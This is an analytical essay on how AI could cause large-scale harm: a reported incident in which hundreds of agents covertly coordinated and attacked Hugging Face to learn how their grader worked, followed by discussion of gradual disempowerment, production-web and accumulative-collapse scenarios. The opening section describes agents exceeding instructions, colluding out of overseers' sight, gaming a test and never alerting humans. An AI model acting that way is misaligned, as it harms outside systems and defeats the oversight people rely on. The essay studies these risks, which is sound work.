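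OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records: two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 took part in the attack.

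Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out what the correct answers would be. But they wrongly believed that the grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't obtained properly, so hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked.

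During the main phase of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them joined in. Participation had been about 20% and rose to that level only after one agent had confirmed a way in. The agents had similar training and tasks, so they might have behaved alike without any communication, but shared training can't explain that timing. METR (2026), which published the same investigation, also reports the reasons that agents recorded. Of 100 that joined during the busiest hours, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 21 in helping the others. Many knew they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

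The 90% figure doesn't describe a typical agent, however. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, no more than 6% used the board. The incident does show that once agents of this kind had gathered, almost none of them held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did.

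None of them tried to alert a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and some of those saw no way to do it. DeepMind's whistleblowers had a complaints address and were losing problems to agents that cheated, whereas OpenAI's agents stood to gain from the cheating. An easy way to report trouble might have helped, but only if someone read the reports.

OpenAI's staff missed several chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity by agents in an earlier test, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the company took down the service those agents had misused, replaced it and resumed testing. Within about a day, agents were communicating again. OpenAI says its leaders hadn't yet grasped how significant this communication was. The attack ended largely by accident, when many agents stopped running at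 the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they searched them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the events under investigation. They had no evidence that it misled them, but they write that they can't rule it out. The danger of using one model to check another therefore applies to investigators too.

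OpenAI's most reassuring finding is that, in preliminary tests, its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and tools that customers get. The automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. This makes a repeat much less likely for any one agent. But if there were a hundred times as many agents, a hundredfold reduction would leave the number that start such behaviour unchanged.

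The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across runs through public code repositories.

### Ability that no member has

Cooperation can also give a group new abilities. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents none of which has general intelligence alone. For example, one agent might search for news for a financial report, a second extract figures from company accounts, a third analyse the trends, and a fourth assign the work and assemble the report. A network with enough specialists, and a good way to find the right one for each task, could eventually do almost anything a person can.

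Their case rests largely on cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper, specialised agents, and common communication standards let these agents hire one another. Nobody needs to intend the result, which might arrive slowly as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning work. Humans might still be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives.

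If this happened, testing each model before its release would miss the most important change. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching instead for networks of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no single member could solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They concede that there may be no clear moment when the change happens.

The evidence is mixed on whether coordination makes AI agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues believe the group of agents in the Hugging Face attack reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The agents shared discoveries, and some sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others. But Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents did with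 the same amount of computing. Searching for flaws is easy to divide up, so coordination adds little. It should matter more when one agent's discovery changes what the next should try, as happened in the attack.

Tomašev and colleagues also wrote when most models couldn't complete programming tasks that took a person three hours. The more a single model can do, the less likely it is that a network of weaker ones will reach general intelligence first. But a network of strong models could still do more than any of them alone, so developers would need to test groups of models in either case.

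### From one network to a whole society

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The incident deserves that description as a warning about how agents behave together, but it is much weaker evidence of danger to a whole society. The attack involved several hundred copies of essentially one model for a few days, and nobody depended on those copies for water, food or electricity.

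To do harm on that scale, a behaviour would first have to spread between different models working for different organisations. Models that refuse to copy it limit its spread, as immune people do in an epidemic. Vaid found some models that refused, as did Papadopoulos and colleagues. If such models remain common, many outbreaks will die out within one company. But this protection depends on models continuing to differ in whether they copy the behaviour, and the studies of shared errors found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

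The behaviour would also have to affect something people need. Suppose maintenance agents at hundreds of water companies share a record of completed jobs. One agent discovers that it can close a job by changing the level at which a sensor raises the alarm instead of repairing the pump, and the automatic check accepts this. If the other agents copied the trick as readily as Vaid's did, the records would look better every month while the pumps wore out, until a dry summer exposed the problem everywhere. People could die. But engineers would still know how to repair pumps, and the companies could stop using the agents.

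The harm could become permanent only if something prevented people from stopping the agents. The agents themselves might do so. In Anthropic's conflict experiment, they fought one another to finish their tasks, and similar agents might resist people who got in the way. OpenAI's agents, though, made little effort to hide from humans, and the ones that lost access mostly gave up or waited. A more ordinary obstacle is the disruption that stopping them would cause. In 2010, one exchange was able to halt every trader for five seconds, and almost nobody outside the market noticed. No one has that authority over agents that work for thousands of companies, and even a government that acquired it might hesitate to use it if those companies no longer had people who could do the work.

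## When AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state

If AI agents replaced most of the staff of companies, newspapers, ministries and armies, people might lose influence over all these institutions, even if no AI system broke a rule or tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary commercial and political decisions could cause this, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

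### Why institutions serve people

The argument makes six claims:

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep institutions this way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because institutions need their labour and thought.
3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
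4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so one that drifts away from human interests can pull others with it.
6. If enough of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

A government needs healthy taxpayers and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep hospitals open even if it doesn't care about anyone's health. If machines did the fighting and their work generated the tax revenue, that reason would disappear, and patients would have to rely on votes and goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that we overlook governments' dependence on people because every society so far has had it.

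### The economy, culture and the state

People do most of the economy's work and buy most of what it produces. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get their money from wages. If AI did the work instead, workers would lose their wages and much of their say over what companies make. Companies would still have good reason to switch, since AI systems can work all night and be copied in minutes. People might also stop preparing for jobs they expect AI to take. If students gave up translation, for example, there would soon be too few human translators to compete with machines.

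Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose people's spending starts at 99% of the economy and grows by 3% a year, while spending that AI systems direct, for purposes no person chose, starts at 1% and grows by 30% a year. After twenty years, people spend 80% more than at the start, but their share has fallen to 48%. After thirty years, they spend almost two and a half times as much as at the start, and their share is about 8%. Whether losing control while growing richer could be existential is a separate question, which depends on whether the loss is permanent.

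Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things that only people use.

Culture also depends on people, because songs, customs and ideologies spread only if people repeat them. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore usually dies out with them, but AI systems could repeat such an ideology without being ruined. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This is weak evidence of danger, because the harm was small and developers learned to suppress the character. In the experiments on persuasive messages,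 ideas also tended to weaken as agents passed them on.

States need people to pay taxes, provide security and carry out the law. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that expects this has to be more careful. Automated police and weapons would remove this check. On taxes, Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

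Oil states don't all behave this way. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. So institutions can keep serving people whose labour they don't need, at least for some decades. But Norway still needs its citizens as teachers, soldiers and civil servants, and retired voters live among working ones, so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anybody.

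### How one loss could speed up the others

If companies stopped serving people, voters might expect the state to step in, and if the state failed to, the press might expose the failure. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on this. First, influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them, as when the tobacco industry used its profits to sway politicians and public attitudes. Second, using one institution to correct another can overburden the one making the correction. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their livelihood just when it no longer depended on them for revenue. Third, companies, the state and the press would all face the same incentives to use AI at the same time.

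A simple model shows how much depends on the direction of these influences. Suppose that AI alone would cost people 10% of their influence over each of the three, and that every percentage point lost in one costs a further g points in each of the other two. The total loss x in each is then

x = 10 + 2gx, so x = 10/(1 − 2g)

If g is 0.3, people's loss of influence grows from 10% to 25%, and if g is 0.45, they lose all of it. If institutions correct one another and g is −0.25, the loss is only 6.7%. The tobacco example shows that g can be positive, but not that it usually is, and the industry eventually faced lawsuits, taxes and smoking bans.

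### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Two earlier accounts describe more concretely how people could lose control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano started from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A police force, for example, can try to reduce reported crime or actual crime. Trial and error works well for reducing reported crime because the results arrive every month, but one way to lower that number is to discourage victims from reporting. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it would increase society's power to pursue what it can measure far more than its power to pursue what it actually wants.

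For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually, Christiano argued, the system would become too complicated for people to reason about unaided, and they would need AI to choose the measures too. Investors would still own profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was having the effects they wanted. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

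In the discussion below *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that this period might last only about a year before AI systems took over by force, though his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The second half of his post describes AI systems that seek influence and turn on people when society is too weak to recover. His full scenario ends much like the older stories about power-seeking machines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power.

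### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies become independent of people. It begins with software that studies a company's accounts and staff and recommends better decisions. Managers find that the software can run their teams directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Before long, companies in materials, construction, property and utilities can supply everything the others need. Critch called this network the production web. One of its members builds software that improves the management software, and within a few years most of the human staff have retired on generous terms.

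Goods are cheap and plentiful, so hardly anyone complains. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with no records to follow. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone is sure that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The machines gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

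Each company's early decisions to replace people with AI make sense for that company. Suppose a thousand companies can each gain $1 million a year by letting AI approve deals without a human check, and each company that does this causes $2 million of harm, spread equally among the owners of all thousand. A company that drops the check gains $1 million, while its owners bear only $2,000 of the harm it causes, so dropping the check is profitable whatever the others do. But if all the companies drop it, each gains $1 million and its owners bear $2 million of harm.

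Critch also told other versions of the story. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers, or banks might automate instead of being bypassed. In one version, regulators demand detailed reports, some countries use looser rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or decline. The outcome is the same because competition keeps replacing slower methods with faster ones, whoever takes each step. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or closing a single company would therefore change little, so he wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure too.

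The companies in Critch's story destroy the air because their real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that nobody chose or can change. Competition alone doesn't explain this, since a fully automated company could trade as fast as its rivals and still serve its shareholders, who need air to breathe. Without such misaligned systems, the story would still describe a serious collective problem, like pollution, but the owners would all have a reason to support a rule against it.

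### What the labour market shows

American workers receive the smallest share of income on record. The official figure was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 63.9% in early 2000, in a series that goes back to 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). On a different measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

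Most of this fall came too early for AI to have caused it, though it looks like what the theory predicts. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so roughly seven of the eleven points lost since 2000 were gone long before chatbots could do office work. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco says the recent gains in productivity predate AI.

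The long decline casts some doubt on the premise of Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share of American GDP had been stable at around 60% for over a century. Their figure comes from a different dataset, but on the official measure labour's share has fallen considerably without AI. So far the income workers lost has gone to other people, such as shareholders, and that doesn't reduce humanity's control over the economy as a whole.

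Unemployment is even less informative. The theory is compatible with both low and high unemployment, so neither can give it much support for now. Crosby describes unemployment as relatively low, which is consistent with the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, where wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. For example, if machines did all the work in a bakery except icing the cakes, they would turn out more cakes, and the people who ice them would become more valuable until a machine could do that too.

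Layoffs that companies attribute to AI have a similar weakness, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales. A shrinking workforce in call centres would be better evidence that AI replaces people, since answering customers is close to what chatbots do. But call centres would also shrink if AI were an ordinary labour-saving machine and the workers found other jobs. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know whether people who lose one kind of work can find any other kind at similar pay. Kulveit and colleagues also want statistics on AI's own share of GDP, how much AI systems spend unsupervised, and how many major corporate decisions they make. Those figures would test the theory much more directly than labour's share does.

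Two centuries of experience support economists who expect automation to keep creating new work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the thinking around them. A machine that could do nearly all mental work could also do the new jobs. People might still find something to do, but if AI can do an hour of human work for fifty cents, no employer will pay a person much more than that. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, and he doubted that we were near it. His doubt is a reason to expect the change later, but it isn't evidence about what would happen once AI became that general.

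### How people hand over decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about delegation, drawn from conversations with AI. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used Claude to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values.

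Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate for any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one summary of such cases includes the complaint "it wasn't me".

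Users rated these conversations higher than average. This supports one part of the theory, because developers who train models on users' approval may end up encouraging people to hand over more of their judgement. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the disempowering reply higher.

The trend is harder to interpret. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users chose to rate. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters.

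The study also doesn't measure the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A man who lets Claude write his love letters still has his vote, his wages and his savings, while someone who sees the world clearly may have no influence over it. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. Teams of people and AI will compete with other people before AI systems do so on their own. If the people in the winning teams mostly approve whatever the AI proposes, important work may stop reflecting human values even though people still officially do it. The study doesn't show that this is happening, and conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total, had the fewest warning signs.

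### Who would own the machines?

The most detailed critique is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that AI systems have owners, who would receive all income if the systems earned nothing themselves. If the systems did earn wages, competition among their many copies might push those wages down to the cost of running a computer. If they still earned a lot, people could tax them. With a 50% tax, people would receive at least half of all income, however large the AI systems' share.

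Davidson concludes that the more likely danger is a concentration of power among a few people, because few own much capital. He finds it hard to see who would disempower presidents and chief executives, since they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control. He thinks scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

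One reply is that ownership doesn't always bring control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud says in an interview with Wilbin that a king may legally own everything and still become a figurehead. He imagines a small group who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but don't produce or decide anything. He doubts that their property would be safe, though he says its loss isn't certain.

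Kings, however, came to this position through open conflict with organised opponents. The English executed one king in 1649 and drove another out in 1688. Keeping people comfortable might also be very cheap. If the economy were a thousand times as large as today's, everything the world now produces would be 0.1% of output.

Davidson's objection therefore weakens the step from lost wages to the disempowerment of everyone, but it offers much less reassurance about the majority, who own little. Workers who lose their savings can earn money again, but people whose labour is worthless cannot earn a living if a government stops their payments. A 50% tax helps them only while the state chooses to collect it and share it out. If a few hundred people permanently held all the power, that would be an existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's standard, which requires only that nearly all humans be disempowered.

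### Could AI strengthen human influence?

Handing decisions to AI can also increase a person's control. Someone who can't follow a 900-page bill might have an AI assistant read it and object to the clause that would hurt her. Davidson thinks refusing to delegate to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

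The outcome then depends on whom the AI serves. A tax office's AI might faithfully serve the tax office, which would not help citizens whose own assistants were weaker. People may also choose assistants that please them. In the strongest version of the theory Davidson could construct, most people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down future risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. He found this more convincing than he had expected. The ratings in the Claude study give it some support.

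Carl Shulman, in the comments on Christiano's post, and Davidson both raise a further objection. The theory requires AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but badly enough to neglect people's interests, and this state may not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose everything else. Either way, the slow phase would be considerably shorter. But better-aligned AI would repair the damage only if the people who control it wanted it repaired, and companies that profit from flattering their users may not want that.

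### Restraining competition

In the example of a thousand companies, a rule that made every company keep its human check would leave each of them $1 million a year better off, so the companies themselves ought to support it. Davidson expects governments to manage this, because few states and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two rival states each gain 3 a year if both hold back. If one breaks the agreement, it gains 5 that year, and afterwards both race and gain 1 a year. Let d be the weight that a state gives to next year compared with this year. Holding back pays if

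3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which is true whenever d is at least one half. Most governments probably care that much about next year. The agreement fails, though, if a single year's lead lets the cheat go on gaining 5 forever, because the other state can no longer retaliate. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more wealth a restriction sacrifices, the more people will try to get round it. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

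Davidson also thinks that people can deal with much of the problem as it appears, because it would develop slowly and they could use AI to help. Christiano was less hopeful about waiting. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that once people had delegated their work to something like a hundred billion AI workers, they would have no alternative to using those workers. By then, he said, AI systems that didn't want the change reversed would be doing nearly everything in the world.

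People might also lose the ability to manage without AI even if no system resisted. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026), an economic model follows people's capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, z, which ranges from 0 to 1. People maintain this capacity by exploring problems for themselves, and AI that supplies the answers leaves them less exploration, s, to do. In the paper's main example,

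dz/dt = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z, where s = 0.85 − 0.6a

and a is the intensity of AI use, also from 0 to 1. With no AI, capacity settles at about 95%. At an intensity of 0.5 it settles at 71%, and just below 0.58 at around half. Any higher, and it declines towards zero. Familiar work may go well all the while, so nobody need notice until circumstances change.

Giving up AI afterwards doesn't always bring the capacity back. With these numbers, it recovers only if it is still above about 5%. That would leave a lot of time to react, but Battu chose the numbers for illustration, and they aren't evidence about any real profession. The point of no return also depends on the assumption, expressed by the squared term, that skills are hard to rebuild once few people have them. That is plausible for surgery, where beginners learn from experts, but less so for work that anyone can learn from a manual.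 If AI makes people explore more, for example by offering rival hypotheses for them to test, capacity rises instead. Individual users would still tend to rely on answer-giving AI more than is good for society, because they get the benefits at once but share the loss of expertise with everyone else. Battu therefore suggests apprenticeships, protected practice and having people attempt a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. These would be much easier to organise while there are still experts who can teach.

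## When small harms add up, and whether society repairs them

Societies repair damage all the time. Cities rebuild after earthquakes, banks refund stolen money and newspapers print corrections, so the harm an AI system does this year may be repaired by next year. Small harms can bring down a civilisation only if they occur faster than people repair them. Kasirzadeh's 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* gives the fullest account of how that might happen.

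### From small disruptions to collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through many small harms and a final trigger. She explains the process with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another.

The process begins with a disturbance. Suppose a faulty AI model undervalues homes in one region. The error spreads because lenders and insurers rely on the valuations. Feedback then amplifies it as lenders offer smaller mortgages, buyers bid less, and the lower sale prices seem to confirm the model's figures. Eventually the system reaches a threshold, where a little more pressure causes a sudden, large change. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass shattering. In the housing example, the threshold might come when depositors stop trusting the region's banks.

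Her main illustration is "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust erosion, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this world, AI systems write propaganda for each individual and adjust it when it fails to persuade. Criminals hack people's refrigerators and mirrors and use them to attack power grids, and laboratories with little expertise design pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

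Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Years of fake news have left people unwilling to believe their governments, so attempts to restore order fail. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario is a weaker illustration than it looks because its supposedly modest trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To see what the earlier harms contributed, we would have to compare it with the same attack in a world where people still trusted their governments and had savings. Kasirzadeh writes that recovery would be extremely challenging and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

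The scenario does show clearly how this pathway differs from the decisive one. The trouble starts with many AI systems that each cause local problems, rather than with one superintelligent machine. The harm spreads along particular connections, such as from banks to employers, whereas a superintelligence could reach almost every part of society directly. These harms interact and wear down resilience over years, whereas a superintelligence that seized computers and factories would gain power with each step and meet nothing that could slow it down.

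The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, discussing Kasirzadeh's hypothesis in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), gives the 2008 financial crisis as a real example of slow weakening. No single powerful bank caused it. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these shortages did little visible damage and prompted no stricter rules. Once reserves were too low everywhere, a shock could bring down the whole system.

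People often reform a dangerous industry only after an accident, but Vredenburgh points out that some accumulating risks produce no such accident until it is too late. The banking crisis was not permanent, however. Governments rescued the banks, and regulators now run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

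### Two objections to the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a collapse in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did.

The reply is half right. When the Maya abandoned many of their cities in the ninth century, farming and learning carried on in China. A worldwide collapse would leave no such outsiders. But connected societies can also help each other. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and before the end of the year people in several countries were receiving vaccines designed from it. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly around the world, but not that the harm would last.

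Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful because nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions will combine. She considers the complexity an advantage because it reflects the real world, and thinks it should lead people to build better monitoring. But a realistic hypothesis isn't necessarily testable, and the more ways harms can interact, the easier it is to tell a plausible story in which they end in disaster and an equally plausible one in which they cancel out. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and leaves it to future simulations to support the hypothesis.

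Her call for monitoring is easier to defend, because people can measure resilience without predicting what will happen. In *Resilience*, Schweitzer (2026) describes a small lake that recovers from each drought, but more slowly every time. Ecologists treat this slowing as a warning, since the next drought may arrive before the lake has recovered from the last. Recovery times could serve as a warning for institutions too. If a city's hospitals took two days to clear the backlog after one computer failure, four after a second and nine after a third, managers would know something was wrong even if they couldn't identify the problem.

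### How much harm can society repair?

Kasirzadeh doesn't express her hypothesis in numbers, but a little arithmetic makes clear what it requires. All the numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured their equivalents in a real society. Let R be society's resilience, which starts at 100. Each year people repair a fraction r of whatever is missing, while AI harms remove d points:

R next year = R + r(100 − R) − d

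Resilience stops changing when repair equals harm, which means that r(100 − R) = d. It therefore settles at

R = 100 − d/r

If people repair a tenth of the shortfall each year (r = 0.1), resilience eventually settles at 70 under a harm of 3 points a year, and at 20 under a harm of 8. If society collapses when resilience falls below 40, it can withstand at most 6 points of harm a year. At 8 points a year, it collapses in the fourteenth year.

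The damage from steady harm levels off because people repair more each year as it grows. When 10 points are missing they restore 1 a year, and when 60 are missing they restore 6. Slow repair can therefore leave as much damage as severe harm. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026), an engineering paper about networks of computers and machines, has a similar result for a single shock, whose total impact equals its initial size divided by the rate of recovery.

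Harm that stays below 6 points can thus continue for centuries without causing a collapse. A collapse occurs only if harm outgrows repair or repair weakens.

Suppose harm starts at 1 point a year and grows by 10% annually. It passes the limit of 6 in the twentieth year, when resilience is still 70, and society collapses in the twenty-seventh. A society with a steady harm of 3 points a year could also be at 70, but it would stay there forever. Measuring only a society's current resilience therefore wouldn't show whether it was stable or seven years from collapse.

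Repair could also weaken while harm stays the same. If harm remains at 3 points but people repair only 4% of the shortfall each year instead of 10%, resilience moves toward 25 instead of 70. AI might weaken repair without any visible failure. Schweitzer observes that improving a system's performance often reduces its resilience. An office that uses AI to do the same work with half the staff, for example, has fewer people to call on in an emergency.

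Kasirzadeh makes a stronger claim, that accumulated damage itself reduces society's ability to correct course. We can represent this by making r proportional to resilience, so that people repair 10% of the shortfall when R is near 100 but only 5% when it is 50. The yearly repair is then

0.1 × (R/100) × (100 − R)

which is never more than 2.5 points, the value it reaches when R is 50. Any steady harm above 2.5 now ends in collapse. A harm of 4 points, which would have left resilience at 60 before, pushes it below 40 in the thirtieth year. Once resilience is below 50, each loss reduces the next year's repair, so the decline speeds up.

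The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how people respond to damage. Society can absorb a lot of harm if people work harder on repair as things get worse, but much less if the damage disables the courts, newspapers and engineers that would do the repairs.

### Would people just let it happen?

Critics of gradual scenarios think they leave out most of society's response to harms. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only self-reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, such scenarios treat technology as if it developed by itself and people merely received it.

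Jedlička's charge is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why they don't expect the state or the press to rescue people from gradual disempowerment. But Jedlička is right about MISTER. In that scenario, resistance leads to more surveillance, protests add to the chaos, and nobody wins an election by promising to restrict AI and then keeps the promise.

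Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because depositors withdraw their money. Similarly, people who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management may vote to restrict it.

People also organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison the data that companies train their models on. American screenwriters negotiated limits on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise more effectively than the textile workers did. But he expects the people whose living depends on AI to defend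 it.

Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, as when Britain settled on a railway gauge in 1846. AI may spread at different speeds and with different effects across countries, because the European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China has binding rules and much tighter political control. Countries that kept people in jobs that others had automated would preserve skills that the others might later need.

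Finally, Jedlička points out that people grow attached to machines that respond to them. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. But people also resist when they feel somebody is taking away their freedom to choose, and an AI system that watches over them and tells them what to do could provoke the same resistance.

Not all of these mechanisms make correction more likely. Attachment to AI makes people less likely to restrict it, and bad decisions can also be hard to reverse. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. So although he achieves his main aim of showing that the future could take many more courses than the gradual scenarios describe, he doesn't show that society will probably correct itself.

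In the repair model, a political reaction can prevent collapse if it comes soon enough. With a constant r of 0.1 and a harm of 8 points a year, society collapsed in the earlier example. If voters and governments force AI companies to reduce the yearly harm by 1 point for every 10 points of resilience society has lost, resilience settles at 60 instead of 20. If the reaction always lags ten years behind the damage, resilience first falls to about 42, just above the point of collapse, and then recovers. If it lags fifteen years behind, society collapses before the reaction begins.

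A slower decline leaves more time for a late reaction, so Schweitzer recommends policies that slow a breakdown. Central banks did this in 2008, when they let some small banks fail but kept the rest going while governments worked out what to do.

Society's reaction can also do damage. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, and even prevent it from arriving. It could also bring revolution or war, or a failed revolt that strengthens the companies and governments it was aimed at. Saboteurs who cut the power to a data centre might also shut down the hospitals that use it. In the model, such a conflict would be another harm for society to repair when resilience was already low.

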